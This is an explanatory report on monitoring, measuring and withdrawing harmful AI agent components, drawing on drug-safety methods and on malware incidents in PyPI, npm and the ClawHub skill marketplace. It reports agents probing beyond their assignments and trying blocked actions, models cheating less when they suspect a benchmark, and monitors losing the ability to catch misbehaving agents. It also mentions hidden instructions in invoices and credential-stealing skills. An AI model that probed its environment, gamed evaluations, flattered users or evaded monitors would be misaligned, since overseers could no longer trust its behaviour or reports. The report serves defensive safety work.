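The bookkeeper has a much harder task. Suppose the assistant emails bank records to a stranger. The mailbox server sent the message, but the cause could have been the retired accountant's skill, the fine-tuned model or instructions hidden in an invoice. The bookkeeper may not even know that these are separate components. If the bookkeeper reports only that "my assistant leaked our bank records", the report adds nothing to the two-by-two table for any of the components.

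The host application could solve part of this problem by attaching a list of components and recent tool calls to each report. But such a list can also make harmless components look harmful. If a malicious skill prompts its users to install a popular mailbox server, every victim's report will include both, and the server will have a high ratio too. A monitor could look at reports that include the server without the skill. If the server's ratio is normal in those reports, it is probably harmless.

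Sometimes the combination is to blame, and drug researchers have methods for detecting this too. *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* describes one that compares reports listing neither drug, only the first, only the second, and both. Applied to AI tools, suppose private data appears on the web in 1% of reports that list neither a file reader nor a posting tool, and in 2% of those that list only one of them. If the tools didn't interact, we would expect about 3% when both are present, since each adds about one percentage point. If the share is actually 20%, the pair deserves investigation even though neither tool looks dangerous alone. Because few reports contain any particular pair, the method also applies shrinkage, which pulls its estimates toward no interaction. With billions of possible pairs of tools, most dangerous combinations will never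 produce enough reports for a signal.

### When the component has changed

Drugs can change too, because the raw materials for vaccines and other biological products vary between batches. FDA reviewers therefore analyse reports by lot number when they have it. But a drug's formula usually stays the same for years, while a publisher can turn a harmless skill into a malicious one in minutes.

A component's old reports can hide a harmful change in a new version. Suppose a component has 1,000 reports, 20 of them about lost credentials. Its publisher then releases a malicious version, and eight of the next ten reports are about lost credentials. Across all versions, the share is 28 of 1,010 and the PRR is only 1.4. For the new version alone, the share is 8 of 10 and the PRR is 40.

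To make this comparison, the monitor has to know which version each user had. Remote servers often don't show a version that users can record, so the time of the incident is the best substitute. EMA's guideline also suggests watching for sudden changes in the total number of reports about a product, though it notes that there has been little research on how well this works and that growing use can also increase reports.

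Reviews also need to happen more often. The cloned skills that Zenity investigated stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks after they became malicious. A weekly check could have caught them if victims had noticed and reported the thefts quickly, but a yearly statistical search would have been too slow.

### When attackers file reports

Some people will file false reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues warn in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that people may try to game a reporting system for AI. They compare this to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with bad reviews. A competitor could raise a component's PRR for theft from 1 to about 9 by adding 20 invented theft reports to its 100 ordinary reports.

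The publisher of a malicious component could also hide its harms with false reports. With 20 thefts among 100 reports, component X has a PRR of 10. If its publisher files 900 false complaints about slow loading, the thefts fall to 2% of the reports and the PRR falls to 1. A registry that looked only at ratios would miss the thefts, so registries should also read every credible report of serious harm.

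A registry could give more weight to reports that come with a record, signed by the host application, showing that the user ran the component. This makes false reports harder to file but doesn't prevent them, since an attacker can run the component and then lie about what happened. Requiring proof of identity would deter more attackers, but it would also deter honest users who don't want their employer to know about a mistake. A sudden rise in reports is a good reason to investigate a component, but it is weaker evidence that the component is dangerous until someone has examined the cases.

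### AI incident databases

The best-known collections of AI failures differ from drug-reporting systems. The AI Incident Database publishes incidents that people submit, and the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts those incidents into further categories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automatically collects news reports about AI incidents through its own monitor.

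Dai and colleagues point out that most entries in these databases are news events, which can involve any AI system. One entry is about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use the software, so a record of its version would have been little help.

Such databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm are possible, but they are a poor source of signals about components because a few stolen passwords at small firms rarely make the news. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2026), Tempest-Walters similarly calls these records essential but selective, since they cover events visible enough for someone to report.

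Security researchers also report flaws directly to developers, sometimes for a reward. These reports can get particular bugs fixed, but developers usually handle each one separately and may not look for patterns across many users.

### Why collecting complaints isn't enough

Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people affected by an AI system report their experiences, an administrator analyses the reports together over time, and certain patterns lead to action. As of June 2026, they knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

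Dai and colleagues base their argument for analysing reports together partly on a comparison of two US government systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from insights in it. Staff at VAERS, which collects reports of vaccine side effects, look for patterns and have discovered several side effects that way. Two examples can't show that analysis made the difference, since vaccines and banks differ in many other ways, but the banking complaints do show that a database can contain useful patterns that nobody acts on.

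The analysis also has to be detailed enough to show when a harm is limited to one group or setting. Doctors noticed early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign that some patients developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, but only later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the increased risk was limited to younger men. A registry that combined reports from all host applications could likewise miss that a server was dangerous in only one of them.

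Some harms come to light informally through social media. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained that it had become too flattering and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The complaints spread partly because the examples were funny or shocking and many people could reproduce them. A bank server that occasionally returns the wrong balance is unlikely to get the same attention.

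Dai and colleagues designed aggregated individual reporting for one evaluated system at a time, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan algorithm. To use it for a population of components, registries and host applications would need to share a database, or at least use the same categories and exchange totals. A publisher that collects reports only about its own server can't calculate a PRR, because it has no reports about other components to compare them with.

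It is less clear who should run a reporting system. A developer that collects reports about its own product can fix problems quickly, but it can also ignore them or keep them secret. An outside group is more independent but has less information and money. Several such groups have closed, including the makers of a browser extension that checked Uber drivers' pay.

### What California's experts recommended

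In June 2025, experts convened by California's governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which gives advice on regulating the most capable AI models. They say that the designers of a reporting system have to decide which events to include, what information to collect, who must or may report, and who receives the results. They recommend mandatory reports from model developers and voluntary ones from users, much like the FDA's system for drugs.

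They also recommend starting with a narrow set of harms, because systems in other fields have collected so many reports that important ones got lost. A registry limited in this way can still discover problems that nobody has anticipated if it accepts reports of those harms from any cause. Such discovery is Dai and colleagues' main reason for asking the public. The registry could begin with reports of lost money, stolen credentials and leaked private data, whether a skill, a model or an unknown combination was responsible.

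A reporting system also needs people to investigate what it finds. The FDA's seven old databases together cost about $37 million a year to run, while Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks. These figures cover different work, but they suggest that a registry with funding only for its database will be unable to investigate the signals it finds.

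### What a useful report contains

Investigators need at least four kinds of information to connect a harm with a component.

| Field | What the bookkeeper's report would include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Registry names of the model, servers and skills, and the tools that ran | The user may not know which component acted |
| Version | Version numbers and content hashes, or a remote server's address and the time of the call | A new version may be harmful when the old one wasn't |
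| Configuration | Host application, permissions and settings | The same component may be harmful in only some systems |
| Harm | A standard category, the date, the loss and the bookkeeper's own description | Categories allow counting, and descriptions can reveal new problems |

Probably very few current AI reporting systems collect all four, though there is no reliable count. Databases built on news stories often lack the version and configuration, because journalists seldom have them. A registry's report button identifies the component, but not necessarily the other components in the user's system.

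Two recent proposals also leave out a list of connected components and their versions. Dai and colleagues give three AI examples, with reports that contain the following: a loan applicant's demographic details and claim of discrimination; a clinician's notes on an AI medical scribe, with its text and edit history; and a ChatGPT transcript with the user's comments. Tempest-Walters proposes eight fields for professionals' interactions with AI, covering the task, the AI's recommendation and reasons, the risk, two quality scores, and whether the professional overrode or corrected the AI. Leaving out the list is understandable when a system has one developer, who can look up what was running at the time, but nobody has such a record for an assistant that the bookkeeper's firm put together itself.

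The host application is the best place to collect the missing information. It could fill in the components, versions and configuration automatically, so the bookkeeper would only have to describe the harm. It should leave out invoices and conversations unless the bookkeeper agrees to share them. Even the list of components could identify a firm that uses an unusual combination, so a public database should contain only totals, and individual lists should stay confidential.

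## Measuring harm rates by following agents in use

Voluntary reports can show that the bookkeeper's mailbox server sometimes sends email to the wrong person, but not how often. Working that out also requires a record of the emails that went to the right person. A *rate* is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use in which they could have happened:

*rate = harmful events / exposure*

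Suppose one mailbox server misdirects 40 emails in a month and another misdirects 10. If the first sent 2 million emails and the second sent 50,000, their error rates are 2 and 20 per 100,000 emails. The second server made fewer errors but is ten times as likely to misdirect any given email.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries from 2024, representing two cases, and twelve from 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. But three of the 2025 entries summarized many cases, and one of those drew on a statement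 by OpenAI about its users. Much of the increase may therefore reflect what companies and journalists published that year.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question before counting anything, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The bookkeeper's firm might ask, "Among assistants that send email through this server, how many emails containing bank records go to the wrong address per month?" An analyst then estimates the trends in harm and in exposure separately. If misdirected emails rise by 50% while use triples, the rate of misdirected emails per use has halved. The main obstacle is that data on use don't exist or aren't public for most kinds of AI harm.

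The measured harm rate also depends on the unit of exposure. An agent that retries a failing tool 50 times adds 50 calls to the denominator, which makes its harm rate per call look low. A rate per hour makes fast models look worse than slow ones, because fast models do more work in an hour. For agents, completed tasks are usually the fairest unit if the tasks are of similar size.

### Logs, samples and cohorts

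The most complete way to measure a rate is *continuous logging*, in which the host application records every task. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists the minimum contents of each record, including an anonymized session number, the exact versions of the model and tools, every tool call with its result, and any approval or intervention by a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a lasting identifier for each agent, so investigators can tell apart two agents that run the same model.

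A harm rate calculated from logs is accurate only for the activity the logs cover. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers don't currently disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor, though the paper cites an OpenAI document that puts the unmonitored share of traffic below 0.1%. Even a small unmonitored share matters if agents can shift their activity into it.

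*Periodic sampling* takes fewer resources. A monitor draws tasks at random, say 1,000 a day, and has people or a language model label the harmful ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system for online content and the very wide daily confidence intervals that rare violations produce. If one task in 1,000 is harmful, a typical daily sample contains one harmful task, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Pooling a week of samples narrows it to between 0.04% and 0.21%, but the monitor then takes longer to notice a sudden change. The monitor also has to keep the labelling model fixed, because an update to it could look like a change in the agents.

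A *cohort* is a defined group that researchers follow over time, including members to whom nothing happens. Daily samples might show that agents do something worrying in 18% of tasks. Following a cohort can also show whether a few agents do it constantly or all of them do it occasionally, and what the agents did beforehand.

### A cohort of 200 agents

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, a study from November, Jiang and Colditz (2026) borrowed this design from research on human health. They compared each agent to a person and its underlying model to that person's genes, because agents that share a model can still build up different histories. They enrolled 200 agents running on nine models from five developers. Each agent had a code interpreter, a command line and a notebook for carrying notes from one task to the next. Every agent completed the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a sandbox,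 for a total of 3,600 completed tasks.

The researchers told the agents which files each task needed and left other files in the same folder. Opening an unneeded file counted as *curiosity*. Going beyond the assignment counted as *probing*, which included looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine, trying something the environment blocked, and using private information found along the way. The researchers scored the logs with fixed rules. The resulting scores for probing matched those of a separate language model in 98.4% of tasks and those of a human reviewer in all 50 tasks checked.

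| Behaviour | Tasks | Agents that did it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 834 (23%) | 110 (55%) |
| Probing | 641 (18%) | 72 (36%) |

The 18% is a rate of probing, not of harm, since an agent that lists the contents of another folder hasn't hurt anyone. It also wasn't typical of individual agents, because 128 of the 200 never probed and the other 72 probed in about half of their tasks on average.

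Agents that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjusting for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. If an agent without earlier curiosity had a 10% chance of probing, an otherwise similar agent with it would have about an 18% chance. The interval is wide, and its lower end is close to 1, which would mean no association.

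Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could prevent 25% of probing (5% to 38%), but this assumes that curiosity causes probing, which it may not. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions might search its own folder first and then the rest of the computer. Locking the extra files would not correct the misunderstanding. Notes from earlier tasks could also encourage both behaviours. To test whether curiosity causes probing, researchers could randomly give some agents a folder without extra files and compare how often the two groups probe.

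Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the last twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Jiang and Colditz describe this as a change over the agents' working lives. But every agent did the tasks in the same order, so the later tasks may have had less tempting files. Shuffling the order would distinguish between the two explanations.

The study is also limited by its sandbox, an artificial office where agents analysed data with no real colleagues, customers or money. Jiang and Colditz state that the frequencies may differ for deployed agents. The study is best read as a demonstration of a method that a host application could apply to real work.

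### The second cohort

In a second cohort, 106 agents running on the same nine models each did 20 tasks with known answers. They failed 631 of the 2,120 tasks (30%), giving either a wrong answer or none. Agents that had more often examined the data before choosing a method were slightly less likely to fail the next task (odds ratio 0.82, 0.67 to 0.98, per standard deviation of checking). As with curiosity, this link may not be causal, since a more careful agent might both check more and calculate better.

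When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Testing only one agent per model would miss this variation. But the failures of agents with the same model were still far from independent. If each had failed on 30% of tasks regardless of what the other did, they would have disagreed in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Disagreement in only 19% implies a correlation of about 0.55 between their failures (1 − 0.19/0.42). Part of this correlation comes from tasks that are too hard for every model.

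### What a clean record proves

Suppose a registry repeats the safety study, looks for agents that send a password to a stranger, and finds none in 3,600 tasks. The rule of three applies to rates as well as prevalence, and it follows from a short calculation. If each task independently carries a probability *p* of the event, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

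*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n*

For 3,600 tasks the limit is 0.083%, or one task in 1,200. An application whose agents do a million tasks a day could have more than 800 such thefts daily and still be consistent with a record of none in 3,600 tasks.

The calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks done by the same agent usually aren't. Because 72 agents did all the probing in the first cohort, its 3,600 tasks estimate the probing rate no more precisely than about 520 independent tasks would. The 95% interval around 18% is therefore at least as wide as 14.5% to 21%, compared with 16.6% to 19.1% if every task were independent. If password theft were concentrated in a few agents to the same degree, the upper limit on its rate after no observed thefts would be closer to 0.6% than 0.083%.

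### How shared models shrink the sample

The agents aren't independent of one another either, for the same reason that they can fail together. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise average:

*effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) ρ]*

Here *n* is the number of agents, *m* is the number per model, and *ρ* is the correlation between agents that share a model. With 200 agents spread evenly over nine models, *m* is about 22. If *ρ* is 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / 11.6, or about 17 agents.

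The 0.5 is an assumption. The second cohort suggests that it is reasonable for wrong answers, but Jiang and Colditz don't report a correlation for probing. The consequences are large if it is anywhere near right. Had none of 200 independent agents ever sent out a password, at most about 1.5% of such agents would be likely to do so. With 17 independent agents, the limit is about 16%. (The formula is meant for averages, so this second limit is only a rough guide when there are no events at all.)

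Enrolling more agents barely helps, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.5.

| Agents | Models | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 18 |
| 200 | 50 | 80 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |

Even these figures are optimistic if models from different developers share flaws. But 17 is too pessimistic for someone who cares only about these nine models. They can measure each model separately and weight the results by use, so differences between the models add no sampling error. The small effective sample matters to a registry that wants to apply the result to other models, including next year's.

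### Detecting a change in the rate

A harm rate measured in March may be wrong by June because publishers keep changing the components. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe existing monitoring as mostly manual and sporadic, and propose formal tests with error rates fixed in advance.

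If a monitor runs an ordinary statistical test on each week's new data and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if nothing has changed. *Sequential testing* controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole series of tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by allowing each of the 52 tests a false alarm chance of about 0.1%, but it is slow to detect small changes.

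The CUSUM (cumulative sum) control chart, which other researchers have used to track changes in the inputs to medical AI, is better at finding small, lasting increases. Suppose the mailbox server handles the same number of emails every week and normally misdirects four. Each week the monitor adds the new errors to a running total, subtracts an allowance of six, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. The monitor investigates when the total passes eight.

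| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The alarm comes in week 6. Four bad weeks in a row are hard to explain by chance, even though no single week was extraordinary. A server that averages four errors a week has nine or more in about one week in 47. An allowance of six suits a monitor who wants to catch a doubling of the error rate. A higher alarm threshold would cause fewer false alarms but delay detection.

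Dolin and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance how large a decline matters, because with millions of tasks a test can detect a change too small to affect anyone. Finding out which outputs were wrong is harder. A hospital may learn only months later whether a diagnosis was correct, and the bookkeeper may not hear about a misdirected payment until the supplier complains. Dolin and colleagues' proposal covers only models that make predictions, such as risk scores, not language models. An agent's errors are more varied, so deciding what to count takes more work. A monitor of components should also mark every new version on the chart, since an update is one of the most likely causes of a jump.

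### Why tests can't replace observation

Following agents in use is slow and expensive, but more testing before release may not be a good substitute, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

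A model that suspects it is being evaluated doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real work for OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

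A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a change in the more worrying direction. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's result, because the added line partly gave away what the benchmark was for.

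So a test can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is in use, and there is no standard way to correct for this. Results from the sandbox cohorts may be misleading in the same way.

A harm rate measured by observing real use can fall while agents behave no better, if the monitor misses more incidents each year. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Operators should therefore regularly plant known incidents in the logs and check how many the monitor finds.

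### The privacy objection

A full log of the bookkeeper's assistant would contain invoices, bank transactions and private email. Removing names may not be enough to protect the people involved. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that conversation logs are inherently hard to anonymize because unusual wording can identify the writer, and argues for limiting what organizations collect and who can see it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) investigates whether an AI system could infer personal facts from chat histories even after researchers have removed identifying details. Lasting agent identifiers add to the privacy risk because they link everything one agent has done for one firm.

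One way to protect users' privacy is to aggregate their conversations. Anthropic's system *Clio* (2024) used AI models to group a million conversations by topic and report the patterns, so no person had to read the raw text. This works well for common uses but is less suited to rare harms, because a group of three similar incidents may be too small to publish without exposing the people involved. Anthropic also still holds the conversations.

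Another way to protect privacy is to log less. The denominator of a harm rate needs almost no private information, because the host application could send a monthly count of tasks for each version of each component. Only the numerator requires someone to look at what happened, and a small random sample of tasks is often enough. The minimum record in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* contains much more, including the inputs and outputs of tools, and the survey warns that logs can become a source of leaks. A firm could keep the full record on its own machines for a few weeks and share only the counts. Random identifiers that change every few months would let researchers follow a cohort for a while without building a permanent history.

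Independent access addresses a different risk, that the company holding the logs might misreport them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI developers, where they could check how much activity the monitors cover and whether agents can avoid them. The raw logs would never have to leave the company. This would be harder to do for thousands of small publishers, and no single company's logs cover the whole population. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, argues that complaints and serious-incident reports probably aren't enough for health AI, but acknowledges that separate stores of data may limit monitoring across organizations.

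### Models that run on users' own computers

None of these replies helps with a model that sends no logs to anyone. The bookkeeper's fine-tuned Qwen model can run entirely on the firm's own computer, without Alibaba, the freelancer or Hugging Face knowing how many invoices it reads. Download counts don't help either, since they don't measure use.

Surveys could provide a rough denominator for harm rates. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey of 1,163 US adults to study AI's health effects, because platforms have no record of non-users. It compares relying on platform data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. A similar survey of businesses could ask which local models they run and how often, though few respondents would know the exact version.

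A monitor could also recruit firms that agree to install a logger and follow them as a cohort. This would give actual harm rates for those firms, but volunteers are probably more careful than average. People who download a model because someone has removed its safeguards have little reason to take part, and their use may be the most dangerous. It may be best to give no estimate for these users, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend when experts' plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

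## Withdrawing unsafe components

Suppose an investigation confirms that an attacker has published an altered copy of the retired accountant's invoice-matching skill, and that the copy sends bank passwords to a stranger. The registry can delete the skill's page within minutes, but if the bookkeeper has already installed the skill, it will keep working. *Withdrawal* means stopping the distribution of an unsafe component and also removing or disabling the copies already in use. It takes several steps, often by different people:

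1. **Report:** a user, researcher or scanner alerts the registry.
2. **Triage:** staff decide how urgent the report is and whether it is correct.
3. **Quarantine:** the registry blocks new installs in a way that it can reverse.
4. **Delisting:** the registry removes the component from its listings for good.
5. **Notice:** someone tells the people who installed the component what to do.
6. **Disabling:** the user, an IT department or the host application stops the installed copies from running.
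7. **Repair:** users change stolen passwords, recover payments and remove anything else that the component installed.

Delisting an unsafe component doesn't remove the copies people have already installed, so a recall also has to reach those users. Deleting the installed copy may not be enough either. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious skills that scheduled a recurring job on the user's computer, which kept the attacker's connection open after the user had removed the skill.

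### How PyPI and npm respond to malware

PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the main registry for Python code. Until 2024, its administrators dealt with malware mainly by deleting the whole project, which is very hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a gentler first step. Nobody can install a quarantined project in the normal way and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. The older practice of "yanking" a release is weaker, because installers can still fetch it.

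PyPI can now quarantine a package without an administrator. It gives extra weight to reports from trusted security researchers, and enough of these reports trigger a quarantine. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the times for attacks on two popular packages, Telnyx and LiteLLM (a library that lets programs call many different language models). In both cases, attackers used a stolen publishing token to add code that collected passwords and keys.

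| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx (automatic quarantine) | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

Automatic quarantine was no faster here, perhaps because it has to wait for enough trusted reports. The delay before the first report mattered at least as much. Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. If the downloads came at a steady rate, about 62,000 happened before anyone reported the versions to PyPI, so even an instant response would have prevented only about half the downloads.

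These times are short even by PyPI's standards. PyPI (2025) processed over 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handling 66% within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. But those figures count only the time after a report arrives, and obscure malware can go unreported for much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), an early study of malicious packages, found that they had been available for a mean of 209 days, and a median of 67, before being publicly reported.

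*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used a maintainer's stolen account or token to release malicious versions of existing packages. Ten were on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and two were on PyPI. An installer that refused every release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, which suggests that the registries removed most of them within a day. These attacks were well documented, though, and less prominent ones may last longer. GitHub, which owns npm, has since made a three-day wait the default for routine updates, but not security fixes, in Dependabot, its tool for keeping packages up to date (GitHub, 2026).

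Registries and security companies also share their findings. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a public database of malicious packages in a standard format called OSV, which scanners can read. A firm can compare the database with its own list of installed packages, even after a registry has deleted the packages' pages. But entries can arrive late. *IntelliRadar* (2024), a system that gathers published reports of malicious packages, found many that the OSV database had been slow to list. A similar database for agent skills would need to list content hashes as well as names, because people copy skills between folders and rename them.

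### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. It started when attackers took over maintainers' accounts and published new versions of their packages. These versions included a script that ran during installation and searched the user's computer for passwords and tokens. If the script found a token for publishing to npm, the worm could release infected versions of that user's packages too.

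GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). It removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known signs of the worm. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure probably refers to versions. Blocking uploads mattered because a worm can publish new packages while staff are still deleting the old ones, but a block like this works only until an attacker changes the malware enough to avoid it.

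Neither measure recovered the stolen passwords and tokens. Although the attack began on another registry, PyPI found some of its own publishing tokens exposed in compromised code repositories. It revoked them but saw no evidence that anyone had misused them. Users also had to find and replace their other stolen credentials, such as those for cloud services, which no package registry could revoke.

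A second wave followed later that year, with malware that was harder to detect. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company ReversingLabs that the two waves compromised more than 1,000 packages and exposed 25,000 GitHub repositories. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can save stolen tokens and start another campaign weeks or months later. A withdrawal is therefore incomplete while any stolen token still works. GitHub responded with a plan to make npm publishing tokens expire after seven days, and it now lets companies revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once.

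Endor Labs (2026), another security company, linked 384 packages and 1,136 malicious versions to a similar campaign that reached npm in August 2026. The first malicious versions came through a project's own automated release process and carried valid signatures, so short-lived tokens and signed provenance did not stop them.

### Removed packages that are still available

After a registry deletes a package, other servers may keep distributing it. Universities and companies run *mirrors*, or copies of a registry, to give nearby users faster downloads. PyPI sent mirror operators no formal notice when it removed a malicious package. In 2024, *IntelliRadar* found over 1,000 malicious packages on popular mirrors, including those of Tsinghua University and Tencent. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) later found more than 4,500 on major mirrors. PyPI itself removed all 219 malicious packages that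 the same researchers reported to it.

A malicious package left on a mirror can do harm only if someone downloads it. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) examined the download records of 861 malicious files and found that 72% continued to be downloaded for a long time after they were discovered. Some of those downloads probably came from mirrors copying files automatically or from researchers collecting samples, so the records don't show how many people ran the malware.

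The clearest measurement comes from Go, a programming language that Google develops. Go programmers often publish their code on GitHub, and other programmers download it through a proxy that keeps a permanent copy of each version. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) found 2,289 malicious versions of Go modules. Most were legitimate code that attackers had copied and republished with a hidden downloader. The proxy still offered at least 99.4% of the malicious versions that were no longer visible on GitHub. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions.

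The proxy was working as its designers intended. Permanent copies ensure that a program built today will still build next year. But they also preserve malware, so a registry with immutable versions needs a way to block dangerous ones.

Since August 2025, PyPI (2025) has published each project's status, including whether it is in quarantine, in a form that mirrors and installers can read automatically. This makes it easier for mirrors to keep up with PyPI, but only if their operators check the status and act on it.

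Agent skills have a similar problem even without formal mirrors. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found four malicious skills that were in a GitHub repository but not on ClawHub, so ClawHub's moderators couldn't have removed them.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHavoc, a malware campaign on ClawHub in early 2026, began before the marketplace had a feature for reporting skills. According to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers published 386 more, including 354 from a single account. The typical malicious skill included instructions to first install a supposedly necessary program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

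On 1 February, the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi had found 341 malicious skills (12%), 335 of them apparently from the same campaign, and had sent ClawHub the full list. According to a security advisory published two days later, moderators had removed the skills by hand.

The removal was incomplete. On 5 February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that eight of the malicious skills they had confirmed were still available. Four of the eight had the same names as skills on Koi's list. Antiy found another 60 packages from one account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total.

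Later counts of malicious skills were much higher than 341, but they measured different things.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Malicious skills | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | Skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's upload history, including removed ones |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Koi's findings after further scans of a growing marketplace |

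The largest count came before Koi's update, so the three figures don't show the campaign growing to 824 and then to 1,184. Antiy's figure includes packages that moderators had already taken down, and it may count near-identical packages separately. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184. Koi's figure more than doubled partly because the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills. Counts also differ because audits define "malicious" differently. *ClawdPwned*, another audit from the marketplace's early period, judged only 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious.

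OpenClaw's founder quickly added a reporting feature that let ClawHub automatically hide any skill that three different users reported. OpenClaw also adopted the scanners described under "Review before publication" and began rescanning all active skills every day to catch those that became malicious after approval.

Some malicious skills still remained available. Unit 42 found five on ClawHub between February and May, and OpenClaw then deleted them and banned the accounts. Scanners had missed one because 22 MB of padding made a file larger than many scanners will process. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly disclosed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. A server that delivered the campaign's malware was also still running more than three months after its first public disclosure.

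Nobody knows how many people ClawHavoc harmed. Koi and Antiy counted skills, and download counts don't show how many users followed the instructions and installed the fake program. It is also unclear how many victims removed the malware or changed their passwords.

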